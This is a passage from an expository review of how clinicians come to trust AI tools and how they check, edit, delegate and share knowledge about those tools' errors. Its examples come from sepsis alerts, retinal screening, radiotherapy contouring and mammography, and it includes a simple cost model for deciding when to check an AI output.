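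Trust may have fallen because participants noticed the AI's mistakes, as Rainey and colleagues suggest, but disagreement alone could also explain the fall. Participants were right only 52 per cent of the time without the AI, so they would have disagreed with even a perfect AI on nearly half of the cases. Their accuracy may have been low because many viewed the images on phones or home computers. Only 78 of the 94 participants gave a final rating, and those who left early may have felt differently.

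The evidence that the AI's mistakes led participants to make mistakes is also limited. Participants' performance improved by a statistically significant amount when the AI was right, but the researchers do not report a significant drop when it was wrong, and only nine examinations could have shown one. At the least, a fall in stated trust did not protect participants from the AI's mistakes.

Few studies can reveal a gap between stated trust and actual reliance. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians and other health workers using AI, of which 57 measured trust. Some used more than one method; 41 used ratings or similar self-reports, 19 used interviews or other qualitative methods, and 17 recorded behaviour such as overriding the AI. Only six checked whether trust matched the AI's correctness. Strong and colleagues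 conclude that this literature cannot establish how far stated trust and actual reliance differ, or in which direction.

### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave the loss of trust after errors its best-known name. As the subtitle puts it, people "erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". Avoiding an algorithm is a mistake when, errors included, it would still do better than whatever people use instead, so a user who drops a system that is worse than her own judgement is not showing algorithm aversion in this sense.

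Later evidence suggests that people sometimes react this way, but not always. The betting game partly fits, since participants stayed too cautious after the AI had become reliable again. However, the game had no human adviser who made the same errors, so it cannot show whether people judge machines more harshly than they judge other people. Strong and colleagues found studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, even though the system was performing within its expected range, and others in which clinicians accepted wrong recommendations. The trivia players showed the opposite of aversion, since they continued to slightly overrate AI systems compared with people.

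Clinicians can also keep using a system that raises many false alarms. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) alerts hospital staff to patients who may have sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) cites two years of data from five hospitals, where TREWS issued 31,591 alerts. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89 per cent of them, whereas users of other alert systems typically respond to between 6 and 45 per cent of alerts. The clinicians using TREWS did so even though they confirmed sepsis in only 38 per cent of the alerts they evaluated.

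The software prompted clinicians to evaluate every alert, and a recorded evaluation shows that a clinician dealt with the alert but not that she believed it. Still, staff did not give up on the system after its errors, perhaps because of what they had used before. At the hospital where Henry and colleagues held their interviews, the previous alert applied fixed thresholds and went off repeatedly for the same patient. Elsewhere, fewer than 20 per cent of the patients flagged by alerts like that one had sepsis. The newer system was right 38 per cent of the time, which was a clear improvement on that figure.

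### What built trust in clinics

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed American hospital. Three later studies also asked clinicians what makes them trust AI. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 people working in cancer care and one developer of medical AI. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) watched five Danish psychologists try out a program that uses patients' questionnaires to suggest one of four treatments. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments.

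| Study | Experience with AI | What participants said built trust |
|---|---|---|
| Henry and colleagues | At least six months of use at work | Seeing how it behaved with different patients; colleagues' word; validation studies; contact with the developers |
| Khumalo and Alaqra | Mostly users or evaluators, with a few non-users | Earlier experience; scientific evidence; certification; testing in their own clinic |
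| Kelly and colleagues | One session with invented patients | Explanations; displays of uncertainty; agreement with their own judgement |
| Darla and colleagues | 22 of 57 had used AI in clinical practice | Understanding the output |

Direct experience includes the user's own mistakes. When Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared, some wanted evidence from a clinical trial. Others said it would take cases in which someone dismissed the alert and the patient later proved to have sepsis. Such a case could raise trust sharply because it shows that the system can detect something the clinician cannot.

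Clinicians find validation data persuasive when they think it applies to their own patients. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled the physician's own. Khumalo and Alaqra's participants asked for large studies with clear results, and for tests on their own patients. Local testing was not always enough. One hospital validated a commercial product in advance, but the product still produced too many false positives once staff began using it.

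Trust can grow simply through regular use. Some cancer clinicians said they were sceptical of an AI tool at first but later felt uneasy when it had not also reviewed an examination. Trust can also fall for reasons unrelated to errors. Radiologists at one institution resisted a tool that others had accepted, because nobody had told them about it early enough.

Clinicians trusted AI more for some kinds of case than for others, even without having seen a system fail on them. In the survey by Darla and colleagues, 75 per cent said they would trust AI recommendations for stable patients on a ward, compared with 47 per cent for patients who were getting worse and 44 per cent each for critically ill patients and emergency patients without a diagnosis. Most respondents had never used AI in clinical practice, so their answers are unlikely to reflect error rates they had learned. They more likely reflect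 how serious a mistake would be. The psychologists made a similar distinction: they would let the program send clear cases on to an interview, but at least one objected to letting it turn anyone away.

### Knowing how a system works or how it behaves

Researchers disagree about whether clinicians need to understand how an AI system reaches its output, or only how well it performs and where it fails. Kelly and colleagues call trust "intrinsic" when it comes from understanding a system's reasoning, and "extrinsic" when it comes from the system's past performance or formal evaluation.

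Some of the best evidence for intrinsic trust comes from the psychologists. Their program showed how probable each treatment was, how uncertain that figure was, and which questionnaire answers counted for and against the treatment. One invented patient had low scores on every questionnaire, but the explanation highlighted an answer reporting a phobia. Several of the psychologists had overlooked this answer and could then check it in the record. After using the program for some time, one psychologist who disagreed with a prediction said that the disagreement did not reduce their trust in the program. But trust weakened when the program gave weight to personal details, such as demographic data, for no reason a clinician could recognise. In the survey by Darla and colleagues, 79 per cent of respondents agreed that understanding an AI's output increases their trust.

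In the sepsis interviews, by contrast, none of the 20 clinicians fully understood the machine learning behind TREWS, and some wrongly thought it checked fixed thresholds, as the old alert had. They did not expect an explanation of the system's logic in a particular case to change their decisions. They also had little time for the explanations it offered, such as stars beside the measurements that mattered most. Some cancer clinicians wanted to know what a model had considered, while others were satisfied with good performance and an expert's check.

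Behavioural evidence only partly supports the use of explanations. Of the 53 studies in which Strong and colleagues found explanations or displays of uncertainty to be important, 38 reported better interpretability and accuracy, but 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. In the radiographer experiment, the heatmap lowered participants' accuracy on images with an abnormality from about 66 to 58 per cent, and the AI's diagnosis then raised it to 72 per cent. Participants saw the heatmap first, so at that point they knew which areas of the image had influenced the program but not its diagnosis. In the cover-letter experiment, people who had learned how the writing assistant worked left more of its errors uncorrected, which also counts against the idea that users need to understand how an AI works.

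Some of this dispute comes from using "understand" in two senses. The sepsis clinicians asked about the system's purpose and the choices behind it, but did not want the mathematics. One said that in using the tool, "I'm applying the judgment of the creators of that tool." Knowing what information a system receives, unlike knowing its track record, can also reveal an error before it happens, as with the psychiatrists' scribe that had no camera.

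How much explanation a clinician needs also depends on whether she can check the output herself. Some cancer clinicians thought transparency mattered less for images, because they could look at the same image as the AI. At clinicians' request, the developers of TREWS made it alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, so that a doctor would have something to verify at the bedside. An earlier alert might help the patient more, but the doctor would have no symptoms to compare it with. She would have to rely on a trial, on past cases whose outcome she knew, or on an explanation that pointed to evidence she could examine.

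Without any of these, she can judge a system only by how often it agrees with her. One of the Danish psychologists trusted the program more because it agreed with their judgment, but saw the problem with this: "But who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well."

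## How trust decides what is checked, corrected or handed over

A clinician who has some idea of where an AI system goes wrong still has to decide what to do with each output. She can accept it, glance at the case, or check the case fully, as she would have done without the system. A glance takes a few seconds but will probably reveal only obvious errors. If she finds a mistake, she can correct only the faulty part or override the whole output. If she can't tell whether the output is right, she can ask a colleague.

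She rarely has time to check everything fully, so she looks hardest at the kinds of case where she trusts the system least.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays when the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

$$p \times d \times L > c.$$

Here, $p$ is the chance that the output is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the check finds the error, $L$ is the loss from an uncaught error and $c$ is the cost of checking.

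Suppose a radiologist counts each check as a loss of 1 unit, perhaps a minute of her time, and each uncaught error as a loss of 200. Her checks find 80 per cent of errors, so a check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above $1/(0.8 \times 200)$, or 0.625 per cent. She thinks 90 per cent of her cases are safe, with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, and the other 10 per cent are risky, with an error rate of 15.5 per cent. On these estimates, she should check only the risky cases.

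The errors she lets through among the safe cases would cost an average of $0.9 \times 0.005 \times 200 = 0.90$ units per case. The risky cases add $0.1 \times (1 + 0.155 \times 0.2 \times 200) = 0.72$ units, which covers the check and the fifth of the errors that it misses. The total is 1.62 units per case. The table compares this with other policies, including one in which she also glances at the safe cases. Each glance is assumed to cost a third of a unit and find half of the errors.

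| Policy | Cost per case if safe cases err at 0.5% | Cost per case if they err at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Check everything | 1.8 | 2.16 |
| Check only the risky tenth | 1.62 | 3.42 |
| Check the risky tenth and glance at the rest | 1.47 | 2.37 |

If her rule is right, checking selectively saves her 0.18 units per case compared with checking everything. If the AI system errs on 1.5 per cent of the cases she considers safe, she instead loses an extra 1.26 units per case, seven times the saving. Glancing at the safe cases prevents most of that loss, and in this example it also gives her the smallest total loss when her rule is right.

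She would find it hard to show that the safe cases are safe enough to skip. To be 95 per cent sure that their error rate is below 0.625 per cent, she would have to check about 600 of them without finding an error. Even if the true rate were 0.5 per cent, her chance of finding none would be less than one in ten. Once she stops checking the safe cases, she also stops learning about them, unless she still checks one in 20 at random. On her own estimates, that would add less than 0.01 units per case, because the errors she caught would nearly offset the checks.

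The value of a check also depends on who does it. Readers in the ImageChecker trial, working without prompts, caught only 43 per cent of the cancers that the tool had failed to mark. If a check in the example caught only 43 per cent of errors, it would be worthwhile only above an error rate of about 1.2 per cent. A reader who tends to miss the same things as the system therefore gains less by looking again than by asking a colleague who tends to make different mistakes.

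Clinicians do not make this calculation for each case, and they may not consider the same losses as the patient, because they spend the time while the patient bears most of the harm from a missed cancer. The English radiographers who went along with flags they doubted did so partly to protect themselves.

Under this rule, over-reliance is accepting output that the user should have checked or rejected, and under-reliance is redoing or rejecting output that the user should have accepted. A single missed error does not prove over-reliance. If the chance of an error was one in 1,000, the radiologist in the example was right not to check the case, even if the output later proved wrong.

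### A shorter look at images marked normal

Since 2018, ophthalmologists at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark have used AI to help screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The software colours each image green, yellow or red according to how many lesions it detects. For *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues interviewed seven of these doctors and watched three of them work for about four hours each. When all of a patient's images were green, the doctors spent roughly 5 seconds on each instead of 15, saving about 100 seconds over the patient's ten images.

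The doctors had reason to be careful with green images, because they had seen the software miss lesions. One said that it "does not perform well enough for me to ignore the green images". The same doctor was unsure what determined each colour, and said that the colours did not matter "unless it's all green, in which case I go through them quickly".

A green label also doesn't rule out everything the doctor is looking for. The software checks only for microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and haemorrhages, while the doctor also looks for other damage, such as swelling at the centre of the retina. One doctor recalled a large tumour on an image that the software had labelled green. A doctor who speeds up because she trusts the software on haemorrhages also spends less time looking for tumours, which it wasn't designed to find. Like the mammogram readers who were reassured by unmarked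 films, she treats the lack of a mark as evidence about the whole image.

The software probably explains only part of the drop in time, because normal images have nothing in them to examine closely and so take less time to read anyway. Bach and colleagues did not time the doctors without the AI for comparison. But several doctors said that the green labels themselves made them go faster or feel more secure. The study did not measure how many lesions a doctor misses in five seconds, so it can't show whether the shorter look was sensible or a sign of over-reliance.

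Other doctors at the hospital may have relied on the software too little. Three of the seven thought it was too basic to be very useful, and one complained that it found only "red dots". A colleague believed it was better than ophthalmologists at finding those lesions. If she was right, the three were giving up useful help with one part of the task because the software could not do the rest.

Bach and colleagues then showed six ophthalmologists a prototype that hid the AI's output until the doctor had recorded an assessment. Three thought it would improve their accuracy but slow them down, and the other three could not imagine becoming more accurate. The fear of losing time may be exaggerated. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, which Bach and colleagues cite, 19 radiologists reading X-rays saw the AI's output either from the start or only after giving a provisional answer. Those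 who answered first agreed with the AI less often and took no longer.

### Correcting errors and finding omissions

A user can correct a wrong output only if she notices it, and finding something the system has left out takes more initiative. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied both kinds of error in a task with no patients at stake. They asked 14 medical students and four medical graduates to mark the clinical terms in doctors' notes and label each one from a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. Each participant worked for about eight hours.

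In the first part, most participants saw ten suggested labels whenever they marked a term, and they could search the vocabulary if none was right. For one group, the researchers had removed the correct label from the suggestions for a quarter of the less obvious terms. The table shows how often participants searched.

| Where the correct label was | Ordinary suggestions | Suggestions with some correct labels removed |
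|---|---|---|
| In both groups' suggestions | 17% | 17% |
| In neither group's suggestions | 85% | 82% |
| Removed for the second group only | 15% | 73% |

Participants had learned fairly well when to search, but what they had learned about the software led to mistakes when it failed unexpectedly. They searched on most terms that the software normally could not label, and rarely when the right answer was already shown. But they searched less often when the software had failed on a term it would normally have got right (73 per cent, compared with 82 per cent). They sometimes settled for a related label or decided that none existed, and they fully annotated only 53 per cent of these terms, compared with 76 per cent in the other groups.

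In the second part, the software filled in many of the terms and labels in advance. The median participant corrected most of the wrong labels, accepting 17 per cent of them. Participants were worse at adding terms the software had not marked. Those with pre-filled notes marked a median of 58 per cent of these terms, compared with 74 per cent among those with blank notes. Only three people worked with blank notes, but comparing each person's results with their own earlier ones shows a similar pattern. The share they marked fell by an average of 12 per cent among those with pre-filled notes and rose by 4 per cent among the others.

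The participants did not notice this change. Everyone given pre-filled notes said the notes made it easier to mark the remaining terms. One participant said she had double-checked for gaps, but the share of these terms she marked had fallen from 63 to 37 per cent. Clinicians' own accounts may therefore be a poor guide to whether they still check carefully.

Pre-filling also saved less time than participants believed. Choosing a label from scratch took them about 7 seconds. A correct pre-filled label cut this to about 5 seconds, but a wrong one added about 5 seconds. At those speeds, pre-filling saves time only if more than about 71 per cent of the pre-filled labels are right. In this study 85 per cent were, so it would save roughly one second per term.

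Participants given the same instructions differed widely. One accepted 8 per cent of the wrong labels and another accepted 58 per cent, and how well they had done the task before did not explain the difference. Flags that showed when the software was unsure had no noticeable effect. Participants might have been more careful with a real patient's record, although they would also have had less time.

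### Senior and junior clinicians

Experience might make checking more worthwhile, because an expert finds more of the errors and may find them faster. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* offers some evidence that senior clinicians check more. It evaluates AICare, a system that shows how a patient's estimated risk has changed over time and which measurements contributed most to it. Sixteen clinicians each assessed ten patients, five with AICare and five without.

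The researchers had usable screen recordings for 12 of them, nine seniors with more than five years' experience and three juniors. Hovering over a point on the risk curve brings up the underlying measurements. The senior clinicians did this an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for the juniors. They also moved more often between the patient's history and current results (1.7 times, compared with 0.4). Both differences were statistically significant. With AICare, the senior clinicians took slightly longer per case (132 seconds, compared with 114 without it), while the juniors took less time (75 seconds, compared with 111). Neither change was significant.

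Cursor movement is an imperfect sign of checking, and three juniors are too few to represent junior clinicians in general. The accuracy results are even weaker. Among eight kidney specialists and nurses, accuracy was 72.5 per cent with AICare and 62.5 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy rose among the five seniors and fell from 73 to 60 per cent among the three juniors, but that fall amounts to only two decisions out of 15.

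Across the 16 participants, confidence rose significantly, from 3.3 to 3.7 on a five-point scale. A clinician who becomes more confident but no more accurate may check less next time, or see less reason to ask a colleague.

### Editing outlines for radiotherapy

Radiotherapy departments provide some of the best records of how clinicians handle AI output from day to day. Before treatment, staff outline the organs near the tumour on a scan to limit the radiation dose to each one. Software now draws many of these outlines and staff edit them, so a department can compare the two versions and see what its staff changed.

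Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy*, audited automatic organ outlines for 1,255 patients at a London hospital trust over 18 months. About 40 people worked on the outlines. The share they left unedited rose from 21.5 per cent to 40 per cent, mostly after the first two months. Changes to the software and to local practice explain part of this rise, but the share also rose when the researchers left out the three structures those changes affected.

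For the remaining organs, the average similarity between the software's outlines and the final ones hardly changed, which suggests that staff mainly gave up small edits. They said they had stopped making changes that would not affect the treatment. For example, the software outlined the whole spinal canal, and staff got used to leaving the parts far from the tumour alone. This fits the checking rule, because they had learned that an error there does almost no harm.

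Staff handled the outlines of different organs very differently. In the table, similarity is the share of the surface where the two outlines lie within 3 mm of each other, so 1 means the whole surface.

| Organ | Outlines | Left unedited | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal canal | 301 | 83% | 0.99 |
| Lung | 671 | 62% | 1.00 |
| Oesophagus | 150 | 39% | 0.93 |
| Small bowel | 127 | 38% | 0.87 |
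| Bladder | 563 | 15% | 0.98 |
| Rectum | 523 | 10% | 0.96 |

They edited the software's outlines of the rectum and bladder almost every time, but only slightly. Both organs lie next to the prostate, so a few millimetres there may affect the dose. They left the outlines of the oesophagus and small bowel unchanged more often, but sometimes changed them a great deal. In one two-month period, the software drew only the lower part of the oesophagus in five of 11 patients.

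Clinicians can tolerate a fairly high error rate if the errors are obvious and quick to fix. *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* reports that regular errors, such as missing slices at the end of an organ, are simple to correct, but reviewers in the study rated outlines of the oesophagus with very irregular borders as failures.

Staff at the London trust thought the software drew the spinal cord too tightly and corrected its outlines, so after about four months the department configured it to add 1 mm all round. The audit also found that staff had wrongly changed some outlines of the heart and the airways, which shows under-reliance directly introducing errors.

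Mason and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall in editing was a deliberate choice and how much was automation bias, but they thought it was probably both. The records don't show whether someone studied an unedited outline closely or approved it without looking.

Two other studies suggest that the software's outline influences even the clinicians who edit it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, compared patients with rectal cancer from before and after a Beijing hospital introduced such software. When oncologists drew the organs by hand, their outlines overlapped with what the software would have drawn by 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they edited the output of the same software, the overlap was 0.88. For the target, the area that should receive the full dose, the overlap hardly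 changed (0.87 by hand and 0.88 with editing). The oncologists may have been less willing to follow the software there, although their hand-drawn targets were already close to the software's.

Wang and colleagues had no independent standard for these patients, so it is unclear whether the final outlines became better, worse or merely different. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* compared outlines with a reference for 25 patients. One oncologist's hand-drawn targets had an average overlap of 0.85 with the reference, and the AI's had 0.74. When the same oncologist edited the AI's targets, the overlap rose to 0.81, which closed about two-thirds of the gap. For the bladder, the edited outlines (0.94) were as good as the hand-drawn ones and the AI's (both 0.93). The differences are small and come from a single oncologist, but they suggest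 that starting from the AI's outline makes the result worse mainly where that outline is poor.

Clinicians who edit the same AI outline tend to agree with each other more than clinicians who draw by hand. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* takes this as a sign that the clinicians are following the software. Greater agreement among a department's staff therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they have become more accurate.

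### Handing decisions over

Using AI to outline organs can also change who checks the outlines. Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring*, collected data on 626 patients from eight English radiotherapy departments. Clinical oncologists reviewed every set of hand-drawn outlines, but they were the first to review only 38 per cent of the AI-drawn sets. Dosimetrists, who plan radiation doses, were the first to review 43 per cent, and therapeutic radiographers 14 per cent.

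These reviewers judged that 15.9 per cent of the AI's sets needed no edits, 64.4 per cent minor ones, 16.2 per cent moderate ones and 3.5 per cent major ones. The new arrangement relieves oncologists of routine work, but many of them see fewer of the software's raw errors as a result. Dosimetrists and radiographers will gain much of the knowledge of where it goes wrong.

The handover did not shorten patients' wait. The AI's outlines were typically ready on the day of the scan, whereas hand-drawn ones took a median of four days. But departments booked review sessions at fixed times, so the AI's outlines had to wait, and both kinds had typically passed review seven days after the scan.

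A department can also let AI decide which images a radiologist reads first. SimonMed (2026), an American chain of imaging centres, reported on more than 510,000 X-rays of bones and joints taken at over 200 sites. Before the AI arrived in 2022, images with a fracture took an average of about two days to report. After its full integration in 2025, they took under eight hours, a fall of 83.8 per cent. Reporting times for images without a fracture also improved, so other changes over those years may have contributed. The figures come from the company's own announcement of a conference paper. A radiologist still reads every image, including those where the AI misses a fracture, but those patients wait longer.

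Allowing AI to clear normal images alone removes that protection. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), Vara's AI was certified in September 2026 to report normal breast screening examinations in 32 European countries without direct review by a radiologist. This goes further than the Danish arrangement, which keeps a radiologist as second reader, but the certification does not show that any screening programme has adopted the practice.

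Under the checking rule, a screening programme would have to decide whether a radiologist should read the mammograms of women the AI has cleared. Suppose that one in 2,000 of these women has a cancer, and that a radiologist would find 40 per cent of these cancers. She would have to read the mammograms of 5,000 cleared women, on average, to find one more cancer, and she would also recall some healthy women. Whether this is worth her time depends not only on accuracy but also on what else she could do with the time and how much harm an earlier diagnosis would prevent.

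Before an AI can clear images on its own, somebody has to set a threshold, usually a score below which it may do so. The researchers at the Singapore clinic similarly adjusted a threshold when they lowered the score at which their tool flagged a chest X-ray. A hospital can inspect a written threshold and measure what happens on either side of it. The ophthalmologists in Aalborg relied on habit, and nobody in the study described a policy of spending five seconds per image on a patient with ten green images. Unlike a threshold, a habit can adapt to the case, since a doctor can slow down when a patient's history worries her. But habits also vary from person to person, as the annotators showed, and a manager may not know what they are.

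For *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare*, Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 clinical staff and other stakeholders about AI that could check X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. Up to 3 per cent of feeding tubes end up in the airways, and up to 40 per cent of those cause complications. The researchers argue that the AI should be one part of the safeguards hospitals already have, such as following guidelines and paying attention to concerns about the patient, rather than a separate thing that a person must verify. Staff could then notice an AI error even if nobody had set out to check the AI. This works only while those safeguards remain in place, and a hospital that trusts the AI may be tempted to drop some.

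Clinicians need some way to see cases that the AI has passed as normal. At the Singapore clinic, a radiologist still reported every film. Opticians in Denmark use the same retinal software as the hospital in Aalborg and typically refer patients when it detects something. Some of the ophthalmologists worried that an unmarked image would give opticians and patients a false sense of security. If an optician relied on the software alone, a patient with a tumour on an image the software had passed as normal would not reach the hospital until symptoms or another examination brought her there.

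Screening programmes could also send a random sample of cleared images to radiologists. With the figures above, a programme that cleared 600,000 women a year and sampled one in 20 would pay for 30,000 readings and find about six cancers. That number would vary by chance between two and 11 in most years, so the programme might need several years to notice a moderate rise in the AI's misses.

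## How colleagues share and record what they have learned

A department encounters far more of a system's errors than any one of its staff does. With the figures used earlier, a radiologist who reads the mammograms of 5,000 women a year sees about four cancers that her detection aid has missed, and she notices only some of them. Ten such radiologists, each reading different women's mammograms, would see about 40. They can learn from each other's cases only by putting into words what they know about the aid's errors, which each of them mostly keeps in her head.

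Clinicians also have a more pressing reason to put what they have learned into words, because they may have to justify their decisions. A radiologist who ignores a prompt may have to explain why to a second reader, to a team meeting, or to an inquiry years later if the woman turns out to have had cancer. If she follows the prompt and recalls a healthy woman, she may have to explain that too. Procter and colleagues contrast this with online shops' recommendations, which a shopper can accept or ignore without explaining the choice to anyone. A clinician has to use the AI's output in her own explanation, and colleagues will judge her by that explanation.

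Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, held 43 interviews at a Brisbane hospital before, during and after it introduced AI for chest CT scans, and found that staff worried about their responsibilities when using it. One consultant described a common view that radiologists must comment on anything that appears on the screen. A registrar (a doctor training as a specialist) said that nobody had settled whether the vendor or the radiologist would be liable if the software made a mistake.

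### Formal, situated and natural accounts

Procter and colleagues call an explanation of what someone did, and why, an "account". They distinguish three kinds, which they take from sociology.

A formal account is a record that people can use away from the situation it describes, such as the minutes of a meeting. In British breast screening, the completed report form is a formal account of how the staff dealt with a mammogram. The radiographer notes the woman's medical history and the settings of the X-ray machine, then two radiologists in turn each add a decision and a comment. Anyone who later questions the decision can check the form.

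A situated account is an explanation that someone fits to a particular listener and moment. People may give one because a colleague asks, because they suspect a colleague has misunderstood, or as they work. The ImageChecker reader who attributed a mark to an artefact, and added that the tool often marked the edge of the film, was giving one. The speaker can rephrase the explanation if the listener looks puzzled, which isn't possible when it is recorded on a form.

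Natural accountability covers everything colleagues understand without an explanation. When a radiologist compares the two views of a breast before deciding about a shadow, another radiologist can see what she is doing without having to ask.

Readers need background knowledge to understand even a formal account. On one form that Procter and colleagues reproduce, the first radiologist's only comment is "new", and the second thought the finding was related to hormone replacement therapy. Another radiologist can make sense of this, but a lawyer probably couldn't. The researchers compare such forms with patient files from a Californian psychiatric clinic that the sociologists Harold Garfinkel and Egon Bittner studied in the 1950s. The files lacked information that the sociologists expected to find, but staff who knew the patients, their colleagues and the clinic's procedures could understand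 them. Similarly, a note about a detection aid that says "usual edge prompt" might be enough for a colleague at the next desk but would mean little to a new radiologist or someone conducting an inquiry.

### Why a private biography is not enough

A first reader who reports something suspicious also gives the second reader some reasons for it. Because they share the same training, she mentions only what he needs. The ImageChecker marked suspicious areas without giving reasons, and every mark had the same status. The radiologist had to work out the reasons herself, either from what she could see in the film or from how the tool had behaved before. Procter and colleagues argue that this made extra work for her and that, for this reason, the tool could not have replaced the first reader.

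They also say the tool failed to improve screening partly because it didn't explain its prompts. The trial they cite can't support this, because it compared readers with and without prompts and didn't test whether explanations made a difference.

They expected radiologists' biography of the tool to be partial and inaccurate. They argue, more persuasively, that radiologists would have to share, annotate and curate it as their experience grows before the organisation could rely on it. Curating means deciding which entries to keep, correct or remove. Even then, radiologists would need a case-specific account of the prompt on the film they are reading.

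Procter and colleagues argue that even a better tool than the ImageChecker would still need explaining, in response to the objection that the ImageChecker produced an unusually high number of false prompts. A tool with good average results, they say, may still do badly on one type of lesion or in one clinic, and its performance may change over time. They add that clinicians have to keep showing colleagues that they are competent, so they would need reasons for their decisions even if the tool were as accurate as a radiologist.

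A Swedish study supports part of the objection. Nilsen, Svedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, interviewed 12 of the 40 staff in a department that used AI to analyse scans. The interviewees seemed fairly unconcerned that they couldn't see how the AI reached its results, and trusted it because it had performed reliably. They were volunteers and may have been keener on AI than their colleagues. Their answers also count only against the need to explain the program's inner workings, since trust based on past performance still depends on somebody remembering that performance correctly.

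### How the knowledge travels

Colleagues share much of what they have learned by word of mouth. A Swedish radiologist described having brief discussions with a specialist who had more experience of the AI when a problem came up. While a Brisbane hospital was introducing its AI tool, staff largely taught themselves, with one registrar saying "I've just figured it out", and learned from each other.

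Brisbane also shows that colleagues may end up with little of this knowledge in common. A year after the tool's introduction, one consultant used it as a final check on complicated scans, another usually ignored it, and a third compared it to a registrar "with clever ideas, but they're all wrong". These consultants worked in the same department and held very different views of the software, though they may have had different kinds of patient.

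Double reading gives colleagues a regular way to share what they have learned, because the second reader has the same films and can see what the first reader wrote. But the form only records findings about the breast, so if the first reader dismisses one of the tool's prompts and writes nothing about it, the second can't tell whether the first had a rule about such prompts, examined this one closely or never noticed it.

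Procter and colleagues see more promise in multidisciplinary team meetings, where surgeons, radiologists, pathologists and nurses decide on a patient's treatment. In the breast cancer meetings they observed, the clinician responsible outlined the patient's history, the radiologist showed the images, and the pathologist reported on any biopsy or tissue removed in surgery. The clinician then wrote down the decision while nurses and administrators made their own notes. Anyone could ask for an explanation. By watching each other in these meetings week after week, the staff learned to recognize a competent reading, even in other specialties.

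A team that knew what an AI system had marked could compare the marks with the biopsy result during its meeting, and Procter and colleagues suggest recording the lesson there. However, the patients discussed at these meetings are an unusual group. Most women with a false prompt are never discussed, because a reader has dismissed the prompt, and neither are women whose cancer nobody has found. A team that judged a detection aid only by its meetings would hear a lot about cancers and almost nothing about false alarms, even though most of the prompts readers see are false. The researchers observed these meetings to help design a tool for predicting patients' outcomes, so they could not see how a team would discuss a detection aid's mistakes.

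Some departments rely on a local champion, an enthusiast who helps colleagues and deals with the vendor. One Swedish radiologist described being a "super user", who answered questions and told the company what needed changing. This gives colleagues someone to report problems to. By contrast, before the Brisbane hospital introduced its AI, a consultant there knew of no way to report problems with new systems. But champions hear only what colleagues choose to mention, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. They also often promote the system, as some of the Swedish radiologists did, so sceptical colleagues may not bother to tell them about problems.

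Newcomers most need to learn what their colleagues know about an AI system's errors. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a proposal by Taussig and colleagues in which senior residents present selected reading errors to junior ones for discussion. A department could do the same with an AI system's errors. One Brisbane consultant wanted monthly sessions on AI cases. Selected errors are memorable, but they don't show how often each error occurs. A trainee who sees six striking examples of missed cancers in an hour can't tell from them whether the tool misses one cancer in ten or one in 100.

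Staff turnover makes all these routes less reliable. The Brisbane researchers could interview only nine people more than once, partly because staff rotated so often, and they concluded that the rotation also limited how much the department learned. They recommend shared collections of training material as well as local champions.

There is still little field evidence on sharing. Stogiannos, O'Regan and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons on AI implementation from senior clinical practitioners*, interviewed only five people, in March 2023, and called for training and teamwork between professions. The Swedish interviews took place in 2023 and 2024. Interviews like these are fair evidence that colleagues help each other with AI, but they can't show how often colleagues pass on a rule about a system's errors, whether the rule changes as it spreads, or whether it was true to begin with.

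### When a false rule spreads

A rule may spread because of who states it. Nilsen and colleagues found that radiologists' opinions of the AI were influential in the department, and one technologist felt secure from the start because doctors had been involved. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had each used AI for chest X-rays for four years. One thought that newly qualified doctors were more likely to accept the AI's output without question, and another said that some doctors were afraid to argue with it. Such doctors may well be reluctant to contradict a consultant too.

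None of these studies documents a false rule spreading through a clinic. Simple arithmetic shows how it could happen, though. Take the earlier example of 40 harmless edge prompts, and suppose that the reader was a consultant. If one such prompt in 200 lies on a cancer, she had an 82 per cent chance of seeing none. If four colleagues each examine 40 edge prompts of their own, the chance that none of the five sees a cancer falls to

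$$0.995^{200} \approx 0.37.$$

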